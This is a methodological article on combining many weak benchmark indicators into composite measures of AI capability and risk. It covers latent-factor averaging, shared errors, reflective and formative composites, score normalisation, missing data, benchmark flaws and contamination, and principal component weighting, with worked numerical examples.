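# Combining many weak indicators into composite measures of AI capability and risk

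## What a composite measure is and why combining weak indicators helps

A composite measure is a single number that an analyst computes from several indicators by a stated rule. An indicator is a measured quantity that gives some information, usually imperfect, about what the analyst wants to measure. School grade averages and consumer price indices are everyday composites. In the study of artificial intelligence (AI), analysts most often want to measure a model's general capability or the risk it poses, and neither can be measured directly.

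Most indicators of capability are benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. For example, MMLU is a large multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems. Other indicators use different units, such as the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR popularised. It is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, commonly 50%. A composite measure puts such quantities on one scale. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks.

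### Why one benchmark is a weak guide

Somebody chose the mix of content in any single benchmark, often for convenience. MMLU, for example, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025, *Position*). A plain average over all questions therefore gives law nearly six times the weight of chemistry, though nobody has argued that law is the better sign of general intelligence. Further training on legal material will raise a model's MMLU score, but it would be odd to conclude that the model had become more capable in general.

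Test questions can be wrong. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath at 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4, the hardest. Scores also depend on testing conditions. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI obtained a mean of 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Sühr and colleagues also point to contamination, where test questions have leaked into a model's training data, and to sensitivity to the order of the answer options.

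A benchmark can also become saturated, which *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines as no longer reliably separating the top-performing models. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) cites their finding that nearly half of sixty benchmarks are saturated. It also cites a review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, in which only 53.4% came with any evidence that they measure what they claim to. So a high score on one test could come from a capable model, a leaked test, a favourable set-up or test content that happens to suit the model, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

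### How closely benchmarks agree

The case for combining benchmarks starts from the fact that their scores rise and fall together. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores do this, on a scale from −1 to 1. On a graph with one test's scores on each axis and a point for each model, a correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. A correlation of 0 means a straight line is no help in predicting one score from the other, and a negative correlation means models that are good at one test tend to be bad at the other. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16%.

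Epoch AI computed correlations among 15 benchmarks, using models' ranks instead of raw scores so that a curved relationship would not distort the result. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, and not much lower, at 0.68, for pairs from different categories. Zhu found a mean correlation of 0.79 across twelve benchmarks, and every pair was positively correlated.

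These figures need some discounting. Epoch AI warns that almost any two tests covering models from many years will correlate highly, because old models are worse at nearly everything. Its time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank the later model higher. Even so, the agreement is strong enough to make it plausible that an unobserved quantity, called a latent factor, underlies all the scores and that each benchmark measures it with some noise.

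### What averaging does to independent errors

The idea takes one line of algebra. First rescale every indicator so that its mean across models is 0 and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 1. Give the latent factor f the same scale. Each indicator x is then

x = λf + e

where e is an error specific to that indicator and unrelated to f. The number λ is the loading, meaning the strength of the link between indicator and factor. On this scale it equals their correlation. Since the variance of x is 1 and the factor supplies λ² of it, the error supplies the other 1 − λ².

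Now average K such indicators, all with the same λ. Every one of them contains the same λf, so the average contains λf too, undiminished. The errors behave differently. If they are independent, a model that was lucky on one test will often have been unlucky on another, and the variance of the averaged error is only (1 − λ²)/K. The correlation between the average and the factor is their covariance, λ, divided by the standard deviation of the average:

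λ / √(λ² + (1 − λ²)/K) = √( Kλ² / (1 + (K − 1)λ²) )

If λ = 0.4, the factor supplies 0.16 of a single indicator's variance and error supplies 0.84, about five times as much. In the average of ten indicators, the factor still contributes 0.16 but error contributes only 0.084, so the average's correlation with the factor is √(0.16/0.244), or 0.81. With forty indicators, the correlation is √(0.16/0.181), or 0.94. The returns diminish quickly, since the first nine added indicators raise the correlation by 0.41 and the next thirty raise it by only 0.13.

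Published AI benchmarks are much better indicators than this example assumes. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports loadings above 0.76 for all ten common benchmarks in an analysis of 156 large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots). With λ = 0.76, the formula gives 0.97 for ten benchmarks, so an analyst would hardly need forty tests. But nobody observes the latent factor, so a statistical analysis can only estimate how strongly each benchmark is linked to whatever the ten have in common, which may not be capability alone.

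### The limit set by shared errors

The formula depends heavily on the assumption that the errors are independent. Suppose instead that they share a cause. Test questions have leaked onto the web, say, and some developers' training data contain far more of them than others'. Call the extent of this leakage g, on the same scale as f and unrelated to it, and let it correlate c with every indicator:

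x = λf + cg + e

Averaging shrinks e as before. It does nothing to cg, which sits in every indicator just as λf does. As K grows, the average approaches λf + cg, and its correlation with the factor approaches

λ / √(λ² + c²)

With λ = 0.4 and c = 0.3, the limit is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Adding more indicators of the same kind cannot raise the composite above it.

| Number of indicators (each correlating 0.4 with the factor) | Correlation of the average with the factor, independent errors | The same, with a shared cause that correlates 0.3 with every indicator |
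|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 40 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Worse, the leak makes the scores look more trustworthy, because it raises the correlation between any two indicators in the example from 0.16 (λ²) to 0.25 (λ² + c²). An analyst who sees only the scores and assumes a single factor will conclude that each loading is 0.5. The first formula then gives a correlation of 0.96 for forty indicators, when the true figure is 0.77. Agreement among indicators is therefore evidence that they share something, but little evidence of what they share.

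Besides leakage, there are several possible reasons why AI benchmarks might correlate without sharing a common factor of the intended kind. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) notes that language models train on overlapping collections of internet text, and that laboratories optimise for benchmarks they know about. Sühr and colleagues suggest that benchmarks might jointly measure just a combination of model size and quantity of training data, which may or may not count as intelligence. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* (Kruasom, 2026) adds that indicators can correlate because they share a method or wording. For example, ten multiple-choice tests may agree partly because they have the same format.

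A shared cause does more damage when it is larger relative to the loading. If λ were 0.8, roughly what Epoch AI's correlations would allow, the limit with the same leak of 0.3 would be 0.94. For weak indicators, the better remedy is to use more varied tests. If half of the indicators in the original example were private tests that could not have leaked, the average would contain only half of the leak, and the limit would rise from 0.8 to 0.94. Adding one test with a different source of error can help more than adding a dozen that fail in the same way as the existing ones.

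### Reflective and formative composites

So far we have assumed that something underlying the indicators produces their scores. Methodologists call a measure built on that assumption "reflective". The assumption goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who in 1904 analysed test scores as effects of a person's intelligence. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, find this sensible for intelligence, since a change in intelligence should alter the scores but not the reverse.

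Their counterexample is exposure to stressful life events, for which the indicators might be a divorce, a change of job and a move to a new home. Exposure to stress does not cause people to move house. The events make up the exposure, and a measure of this sort is called formative. In an equation the arrow turns round, and the quantity of interest becomes a weighted sum of its parts:

η = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_Kx_K

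Bollen and Bauldry divide formative measures into two kinds. In the first, the listed parts are causes of a real quantity that also has other causes, so the equation needs an extra term for whatever the list leaves out. In the second, the analyst defines the quantity as the sum of the parts, so there is no extra term, and the weights are choices rather than claims about cause and effect. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses*, a psychiatric paper, calls the formative approach "measurement by fiat" because some authority decrees which criteria make up the thing being measured.

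Analysts usually treat general capability as reflective. Epoch AI, for example, designed the ECI to capture a single capability factor, citing the high correlations between benchmarks. By contrast, analysts usually treat overall risk as formative. A risk composite might cover a model's usefulness to someone planning a cyberattack, its usefulness to someone making a biological weapon, and its tendency to evade human oversight. These may have no common cause, and a model that is dangerous in only one of these ways is still dangerous.

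The choice determines which indicators an analyst may drop. In a reflective composite the indicators are largely interchangeable, so according to Kruasom, removing one may reduce reliability somewhat, but what the composite measures stays much the same. In the λ = 0.4 example, going from ten indicators to nine lowers the composite's correlation with the factor from 0.81 to 0.79. An indicator that barely correlates with the rest is a good candidate for removal because it probably has a low loading.

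The same pruning rule can ruin a formative composite. Suppose two models are scored from 0 to 100 on the three dangers above, with equal weights. The first scores 20 on cyberattack, 95 on biology and 25 on evading oversight, for an average of 47. The second scores 40 on each, for an average of 40. If the biology score happens to be unrelated to the other two across all models, a routine statistical check would flag it for removal. Without it, the first model drops to 23, the second stays at 40, and the composite no longer counts the most serious danger in the data. Kruasom accordingly holds that the parts of a formative measure need not correlate, and that internal consistency is not a test of its validity. The measure should instead be checked for how well its parts cover the subject. The averaging formula does not apply across the parts either, because there is no hidden factor for their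 sum to approach.

Both labels can be disputed, and the capability label currently is. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each must be worked on separately, but developers supply them together because customers want them all. The post finds a little evidence for the contingent world. After the general tendency is removed, a weaker pattern remains in which Claude models do well at tasks requiring many steps of independent action and less well at vision and mathematics. This is about what we would expect if Anthropic had concentrated on the multi-step tasks. The pattern is only borderline significant,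 and the post draws no strong conclusion from it.

If the contingent account is even partly right, mathematics and coding tests are not fully interchangeable, and a capability composite that loses all its mathematics tests measures something somewhat different, however well the remaining tests agree. It is therefore safer to prune tests within a domain than across domains. The same applies to risk, where a formative composite can contain reflective groups of indicators. Five tests of cyberattack skill may well measure the same ability, so an analyst can drop the worst of them and lose little information. But if the analyst drops all five because cyber skill correlates poorly with the other dangers, the composite will no longer measure the same overall risk.

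## Choosing the indicators and preparing the table of scores

An analyst building a composite starts from a table of scores with one row per AI model and one column per indicator. Before choosing weights, the analyst makes several decisions about this table, and some of them can change which model ranks first.

### Stating the target and selecting indicators

The analyst first has to define what the composite should measure. "Coding ability", for example, could mean writing code that passes automatic tests, or writing code that a project's maintainers would accept. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects, uses automatic tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the tests and would have rejected many of them. Targets are often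 vaguer. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, roughly half of language-model benchmarks test abstract qualities such as "reasoning" without a clear, uncontested definition.

Fixing the selection rule before looking at any scores is safer, since an analyst who has seen them can drop whichever test hurts a favoured conclusion. Zhu did this, keeping a benchmark if at least sixty models had a score on it. But selecting for coverage can also change what the composite measures. Zhu excluded the only test that involves images, because requiring it would have cut the number of models with complete scores from 96 to at most 66, so the remaining table does not measure vision. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) drew on benchmarks collected by Epoch AI, which favours tests that are widely used, not yet saturated and close to economically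 valuable work. They acknowledge that their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

### What a column and a row stand for

Every column should be scored in the same direction. In a capability composite, a higher value means a more capable model, so the analyst subtracts a rate of false statements from 100%. In a risk composite, a higher value means more danger, so the analyst leaves a score for cyberattack skill as it is but reverses the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests. The analyst should also take the logarithm of time horizons. Going from one minute to two doubles the horizon, as does going from one hour to two, but in raw minutes the second increase would count sixty times as much.

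Zero and 100% should also mean the same thing throughout. If pure guessing earns c, and faulty questions limit a perfect model to u, the rescaled score is

s′ = (s − c) / (u − c)

On a four-option test with no faulty questions, the score expected from guessing (c) is 25% and the highest achievable score (u) is 100%, so a raw score of 70% becomes 60% after rescaling. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes the corrections for guessing and for faulty questions in the ECI, whose list of benchmarks has grown to 59. FrontierMath's original Tiers 1–3 had a 43% error rate, which lowers u to 57%, so a raw score of 40% becomes 70%.

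Estimates of u can be unreliable. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports a check by the company FutureHouse that put the error rate in part of a very hard academic test at about 30%. Scale AI, one of the test's makers, ran its own check and found an error rate of 18%. A raw score of 50% would be corrected to 71% using the first estimate and 61% using the second.

Many models now have several reasoning settings, which control how much computation they spend before answering, so a row can be a model or a model at one setting. Epoch AI uses one row per model and takes the highest score on each benchmark across settings. This suits questions about what a model can do at its best, but the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. If five settings are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of the five will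 on average be 3.5 points too high. A model tested at only one setting doesn't have this upward bias. Zhu instead gives each setting its own row, which avoids the problem but makes a model with six settings count six times in every mean and correlation. He therefore planned to repeat the analysis with one row per model as a check.

The test set-up affects some benchmarks far more than others. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that one model's average score on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and randomness settings. With only 198 questions in the benchmark, these differences were not statistically significant. Scores on tests of multi-step work depend much more on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page records a scaffold upgrade in February 2026 that raised scores significantly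 and led Epoch AI to re-run key models. An analyst who mixed results from before and after the upgrade in one column would mistake the scaffold's effect for an improvement in the newer models.

### Putting the columns on one scale

Four methods are commonly used to make columns comparable. A z-score is the number of standard deviations a score lies above or below the column's mean. Min-max scaling sets the lowest score in the column to 0 and the highest to 1. Ranking keeps only the order of the scores. The logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, where p is the share of right answers. All four preserve the order of models within a column, but they produce different gaps between models, and an average across columns depends on the size of those gaps.

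Suppose three models take two tests with equal weights:

| Model | Test X | Test Y | Mean z-score | Mean min-max score | Mean rank | Mean logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 1.5 | 1.74 |
| B | 90% | 50% | 0.76 | 0.89 | 1.5 | 1.10 |
| C | 60% | 20% | −1.36 | 0.00 | 3 | −0.49 |

Model B scores higher with z-scores and min-max scaling, because its 10-point lead on test Y is larger than A's 8-point lead on test X, relative to the spread of scores on each test. Model A scores higher with logits, because it gets 2% of the questions on test X wrong, while B gets 10% wrong. The two models tie when ranks are used.

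Z-scores and min-max scores also depend on the other models in the table. If C had scored 80% and 10%, both methods would put A ahead of B, although neither A nor B had changed. Logits don't have this weakness, but they magnify small differences near the ends of the scale. On a 200-question test, one more right answer adds 0.02 to the logit of a model at 50% and 0.29 to that of a model at 98%. If a few questions are faulty, most of that difference may be noise. A score of exactly 100% has no finite logit. The ECI's fitting method has a similar problem with extreme scores, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* deals with it by moving every score into the range 0.1% to 99.9%.

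The choice between z-scores and logits may depend on the indicators' units. Zhu used z-scores because his columns included a rating computed from head-to-head comparisons, and such a rating has no logit. If every column is a percentage, it seems sensible to compute the composite both ways and treat any ranking that changes as undecided.

### Counting the same thing twice

When every column in the table has equal weight, a skill with two columns counts twice as much as a skill with one. Suppose model P scores 80% in mathematics and 60% in coding, while model Q scores 60% and 75%. Their averages are 70 and 67.5. If someone splits the coding benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and enters each as a column, coding makes up two-thirds of the average. P then falls to 66.7 and Q rises to 70, although neither model's answers have changed. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their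 own method, where splitting a benchmark doubles its weight. They used whole-benchmark averages because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

An index can double count content even when nobody has split a benchmark on purpose. The ECI's list includes both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and both OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI prevents the most obvious double counting by using only the new version's score when a model has scores on both the old and new versions. Shared content can also be hard to spot from benchmark names. The Oxford Internet Institute found that 38% of benchmarks reuse existing benchmarks or exams.

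A high correlation is not enough to identify a near-duplicate, because two good tests of the same ability ought to correlate. What matters is whether they agree more than their shared dependence on general capability would explain. If two tests have loadings λ₁ and λ₂ on the latent factor and correlate r with each other, the correlation between their leftovers is

(r − λ₁λ₂) / √((1 − λ₁²)(1 − λ₂²))

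If two columns each have a loading of 0.85 on general capability, that alone would give them a correlation of 0.72. If the observed correlation is 0.75, only 0.10 remains after controlling for general capability. If it is 0.95, 0.82 remains, and the two columns are nearly the same test. In that case, the analyst can average them into a single column or give each half the usual weight.

The calculation needs enough models with scores on both tests. Epoch AI required at least five shared models per pair for the correlations given earlier. With only five, an observed correlation of 0.73 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.98, so when few models have scores on both tests, it is better to look at the questions themselves.

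### Empty cells

Real score tables are mostly empty. Ho and colleagues' data contain 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores fill about 19% of the table's 6,802 cells, or roughly seven per model, even after the removal of every model with three scores or fewer.

Scores are not missing at random, because few people run an old model on a new, hard test, or a new model on a test that every recent model passes. Developers may also publish only their best results. Epoch AI's *FAQ* responds to this concern by pointing to Epoch's own evaluations and to independent leaderboards, which report scores whatever the outcome. But 14 of the 59 benchmarks in the ECI, mostly older ones such as MMLU, rely on developer-reported scores.

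Averaging whatever scores exist would be a mistake, because it can rank a weaker model above a stronger one that was also given harder tests. A model that scored 90% on an easy test and 40% on a hard one would average 65%, which is lower than the average of a weaker model that scored 85% on the easy test and was never given the hard one.

One remedy is to drop incomplete rows. Zhu began with 548 rows, of which 421 met his coverage rule and 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Those 96 support a clean analysis, but his conclusions apply only to frontier models that have been tested on the economic benchmarks. Dropping incomplete rows from Ho and colleagues' table, whose tests date from 2016 to 2025, would probably leave none.

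Imputation keeps incomplete rows by filling each gap with an estimate. The crudest version uses the column's mean. If only strong models have taken a hard test and they average 40%, an old model that would have scored 2% receives 40%. Predicting each missing score from the model's other scores is much better, but the predictions fall exactly on the fitted line, so the benchmarks appear to agree more closely than they do. Multiple imputation reduces this problem by adding random error to each prediction, repeating the whole analysis many times and reporting how much the results vary.

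The third approach fits a statistical model to the existing scores without filling in the gaps. Ho and colleagues use an item response model, which predicts a score from an AI model's ability and the test's difficulty and slope. A low score on a hard test therefore does not count against the AI model as it would in a plain average. This approach is the most defensible choice for tables this sparse, but it still assumes that, after accounting for ability and difficulty, the missing scores would have been no worse than the published ones. Suppose a developer runs ten equally hard tests, each with a random error of 3 points, and publishes the best five. The published scores will be about 2 points too high on average, and readers will not be able to detect this from the table.

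A row also needs scores that aren't too close to 0% or 100%. A model that scores 1% on six hard tests is clearly less capable than those tests require, but we can't tell by how much. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

### Faulty questions, contamination and saturation

Careful checking before release does not guarantee a sound benchmark. Three experts reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024, and Epoch AI once estimated its error rate at 5–10%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a closer review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws. The most common flaw was that the tests required details missing from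 the problem description. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the description.

Those flawed problems number about 82, so about 16% of the benchmark is flawed even if every problem outside the audit is sound. A model that could solve only the fair problems would therefore score at most about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and readers might easily have taken this slowdown for a limit of the models.

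Contamination makes this worse, because a leaked answer helps most when the question is unfair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in one case after recalling release notes that mentioned the unstated detail. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question a model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. These findings don't show how many points each model gained, but they do mean that a higher score near the top of the scale may reflect more exposure to the answers. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though it remains in the ECI's list.

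OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, some because their tests are so thin that an incomplete fix passes. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its coding index because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that replacing this one benchmark raised the index score of OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76, moving it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73.

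FrontierMath's errors seem to have done less harm to rankings. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores rose but rankings stayed broadly similar. This would be expected if a wrong answer key lowers every model's score by about the same amount. An error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the harm done to rankings, because a benchmark with 40% random errors may still rank models well, while a much smaller number of leaked questions can favour one developer.

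Audits are expensive, but statistics can help reviewers choose which questions to check. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* uses patterns in models' answers to flag suspicious questions for human review. One warning sign is that weak models get a question right more often than strong ones. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the top-flagged questions were flawed. This figure doesn't show how many flawed questions the method missed.

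Saturation damages an indicator even when every question is sound. Zhu cites a finding by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues that saturation becomes more common as benchmarks age. For example, if models average 50% on a 200-question test and their true abilities have a standard deviation of 15 points, chance in the choice of questions adds an error of about 3.5 points, so 95% of the variance in scores is real. If the leading models later average 96% and their true abilities on the test have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the error falls to 1.4 points, but only about a third of the variance is real. Computing z-scores among those leading models would magnify these mostly random differences and give the column as much influence as any other. The same test may still separate weaker models, which is a reason to keep it in a composite that covers many years.

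Very hard tests have the opposite problem. Ho and colleagues think their own difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are too high, because few models have yet scored well on these benchmarks.

### A checklist for accepting an indicator

An indicator that fails one of these checks may still be usable after a correction or with a lower weight.

- State in one sentence what the indicator measures and why more of it means more of the target.
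- Reverse or transform it if necessary, and set guessing to zero and the best achievable score to one.
- Check that one set-up produced all the scores. If the scaffold or question set changed, treat the results as two columns.
- Find out who reported the scores, and prefer sources that publish bad results too.
- Count the models that share this test with each of the others. A column with almost no overlap adds little.
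- Look at the models the composite has to separate. Most should score between 10% and 90%, with gaps larger than the sampling error.
- Have experts read the questions that strong models fail, along with a sample of those they pass, since lenient grading shows up only in the second group.
- Ask whether the questions or answers were public before the models' training ended, and probe the models for memorised answers if they were.
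- Compute the leftover correlation with similar tests, and let near-duplicates share one weight.
- Recompute the composite without the indicator. If the leading model changes, publish both rankings.

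## Computing a single score with principal components

Once every column of the score table is on the same scale, the analyst has to decide how much each indicator should count. Principal component analysis (PCA) derives the weights from the scores, without anyone having to judge which tests matter. It needs a complete table, or one with so few gaps that filling them in has little effect on the result.

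### Deriving the weights

Let z₁ to z_K be the indicators after standardisation, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A composite gives every model the score

t = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_Kz_K

For two indicators whose correlation is r, the variance of t across models is w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂r. For any number of indicators, it is wᵀRw, where w is the column of weights and wᵀ is the same weights written as a row. R is the correlation matrix, a square table of the correlations between every pair of indicators, with 1s on the diagonal.

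The first principal component is the composite with the largest variance. Variance is a sensible thing to maximise because, as with averaging, shared variation adds up while independent errors partly cancel. But doubling all the weights would quadruple the variance without changing anything of interest, so the weights must have a fixed length, wᵀw = 1. To maximise wᵀRw under that condition, we add a multiplier μ and look for the point where the derivative of

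wᵀRw − μ(wᵀw − 1)

with respect to w is zero. This gives 2Rw − 2μw = 0, or

Rw = μw

A set of weights that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of R, and μ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by wᵀ gives wᵀRw = μ, so the eigenvalue is the variance of the composite. The first principal component is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The second is the eigenvector with the next largest eigenvalue, and its scores are uncorrelated with those of the first.

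Written out for a single indicator k, the equation becomes

w_k = (r_k1w₁ + r_k2w₂ + … + r_kKw_K) / μ

An indicator gets a large weight if it correlates with other indicators that have large weights, and the equation has no term for how well the indicator measures capability or risk.

The covariance between the component and indicator k is μw_k. Dividing it by the component's standard deviation, √μ, gives their correlation, √μ·w_k, which is the indicator's loading on the component. Some papers call the weights themselves loadings, so a table of loadings may contain either quantity. The eigenvalues of R add up to K, so the first component explains a share μ/K of the total variance. Reversing the sign of every weight leaves the variance unchanged, so the analyst picks the sign that gives better models higher scores.

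### A worked example

Suppose five models have taken three tests:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Vision | Mean z-score | First component | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 45% | 40% | −1.00 | −1.99 | 85.0 |
| B | 40% | 55% | 10% | −0.83 | −1.19 | 91.0 |
| C | 50% | 75% | 50% | 0.67 | 1.19 | 109.0 |
| D | 60% | 60% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.85 | 106.4 |
| E | 80% | 65% | 30% | 0.50 | 1.14 | 108.6 |

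The means are 50, 60 and 40, and the standard deviations are 20, 10 and 20. Model E's z-scores are therefore 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Across the five models, the correlation is 0.65 between maths and coding, 0.15 between maths and vision, and 0.25 between coding and vision.

The largest eigenvalue of this correlation matrix is 1.76, so the first component explains 1.76/3, or 59%, of the variance. Its weights are 0.65 for maths, 0.67 for coding and 0.35 for vision, and its loadings are 0.86, 0.89 and 0.47. Model E scores 1.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.67 − 0.5 × 0.35, or 1.14. The last column shows each component score divided by √1.76, multiplied by 10 and added to 100, which gives an index with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10.

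With equal weights, C and D tie for first and E comes third. With the component's weights, E overtakes D, because D's best result is on the vision test, which correlates least with the others. This change is an improvement if the vision test is a noisy measure of general capability, and a mistake if it measures a separate ability that the analyst wants to count. The analyst can't determine which is the case from the correlations alone.

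Skipping the standardisation would have changed the result much more. If the analyst applies PCA to the raw percentages, the weights become 0.74, 0.31 and 0.59, and D comes first. Coding drops from the largest weight to the smallest only because its scores are half as spread out. Analysts often standardise first because of this dependence on scale, which Gao and Tsay (2023) warn about in *Supervised Dynamic PCA*.

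### Variance explained is not accuracy

The ten indicators that each correlate 0.4 with a latent factor make a good test case, because we know how well their composite tracks the factor. If their errors are independent, every pair correlates 0.4², or 0.16. By symmetry, the first component weights all ten equally, at 1/√10. Each row of the correlation matrix R adds up to 1 + 9 × 0.16, so the first eigenvalue is 2.44. The other nine eigenvalues are 0.84 each.

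The component thus explains only 24% of the variance, but its correlation with the factor is 0.81. The correlation comes from the averaging formula, which applies because the component is an equally weighted average in all but scale. Variance explained is the share of the indicators' variation that the component reproduces, and 84% of that variation is error that a good composite should discard. Even a perfect measure of the factor would explain only 16%. The component explains more because it absorbs some of the errors.

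| Ten or forty indicators, each correlating 0.4 with the factor | First eigenvalue | Variance explained | Correlation of component with factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, independent errors | 2.44 | 24.4% | 0.81 |
| Forty, independent errors | 7.24 | 18.1% | 0.94 |
| Ten, plus a shared leak that correlates 0.3 with each | 3.25 | 32.5% | 0.70 |

Going from ten indicators to forty makes the component much more accurate but lowers the variance it explains. Adding a shared error, such as leaked test questions, makes the component less accurate but raises the variance it explains. An analyst who chose among these three composites by explained variance would therefore choose the least accurate one.

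Because the component absorbs error, the loadings are inflated too. In the first row, each indicator's loading is √(2.44/10), or 0.49, although its correlation with the factor is 0.4. The loading is higher because each indicator is part of the component, so the correlation between them is partly the indicator's correlation with itself.

PCA also gives too much weight to tests that largely duplicate each other. Suppose four tests each correlate 0.63 with the factor, and most pairs correlate 0.4, but two of the tests share many questions and correlate 0.9. The best possible weights would give these near-duplicates 35% of the total weight, while equal weights give them 50% and PCA gives them 58%. The loss of accuracy is modest here, since the score correlates 0.79 with the factor under PCA, 0.81 under equal weights and 0.82 under the best weights. The loss would grow if the table held more near-duplicates.

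### When estimated weights fail

So far we have assumed that the correlations are known exactly. In practice, the analyst estimates them from a limited number of models, and some correlations appear by chance. PCA is vulnerable to this because it finds the direction with the most variance, whether that variance comes from a factor or from chance.

Random matrix theory, the study of the eigenvalues of large tables of random numbers, gives the size of this effect. Let n be the number of models and let γ = K/n. Even if the indicators have nothing in common, the first eigenvalue of a large table approaches (1 + √γ)² rather than 1. With ten indicators and 20 models, γ is 0.5 and the formula gives 2.9, or 29% of the variance. The typical value in so small a table is somewhat lower, but still about as large as the 2.44 that a real factor produced above. With 20 models, the variance explained by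 the first component is therefore weak evidence that a factor exists.

Now add a factor. Let β be the ratio of factor variance to error variance along the true weights. In a large table, the first component contains information about the factor only if

β > √γ

In *Mathematics of Data Science*, Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) derive this threshold and illustrate it with simulated tables of 500 variables and 1,000 observations, for which √γ is 0.71. One eigenvalue was clearly larger than the rest when β was 1.5, but when β was 0.5 the eigenvalues looked just like those of pure noise, even though the data contained the factor. In *Asymptotics of eigenstructure of sample correlation matrices for high-dimensional spiked models*, Morales-Jimenez, Johnstone and colleagues (2018) find the same threshold for correlation matrices, so standardising the columns does not change it.

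For K indicators with equal loadings λ, the ratio is

β = Kλ² / (1 − λ²)

Ten indicators with loadings of 0.2 give β = 0.4/0.96, or 0.42, which is below the threshold of √0.5, or 0.71, for 20 models. PCA weights estimated from those 20 models would therefore be mostly noise. An equally weighted average of the same ten indicators still has a correlation of √(0.4/1.36), or 0.54, with the factor, which makes it a crude but usable measure.

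Above the threshold the estimated weights are better but still imperfect. Morales-Jimenez and colleagues give the limit for the squared overlap between the estimated and the true weights, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. In the notation used here it is

q = (1 − γ/β²) / (1 + γ/β)

When the analyst applies the estimated weights to a new model, the composite's correlation with the factor is √(βq/(1 + βq)). Putting ten indicators into these formulas gives the following approximate values:

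| Loading of each indicator | Equal weights | PCA weights from 20 models | PCA weights from 100 models | PCA weights from 500 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

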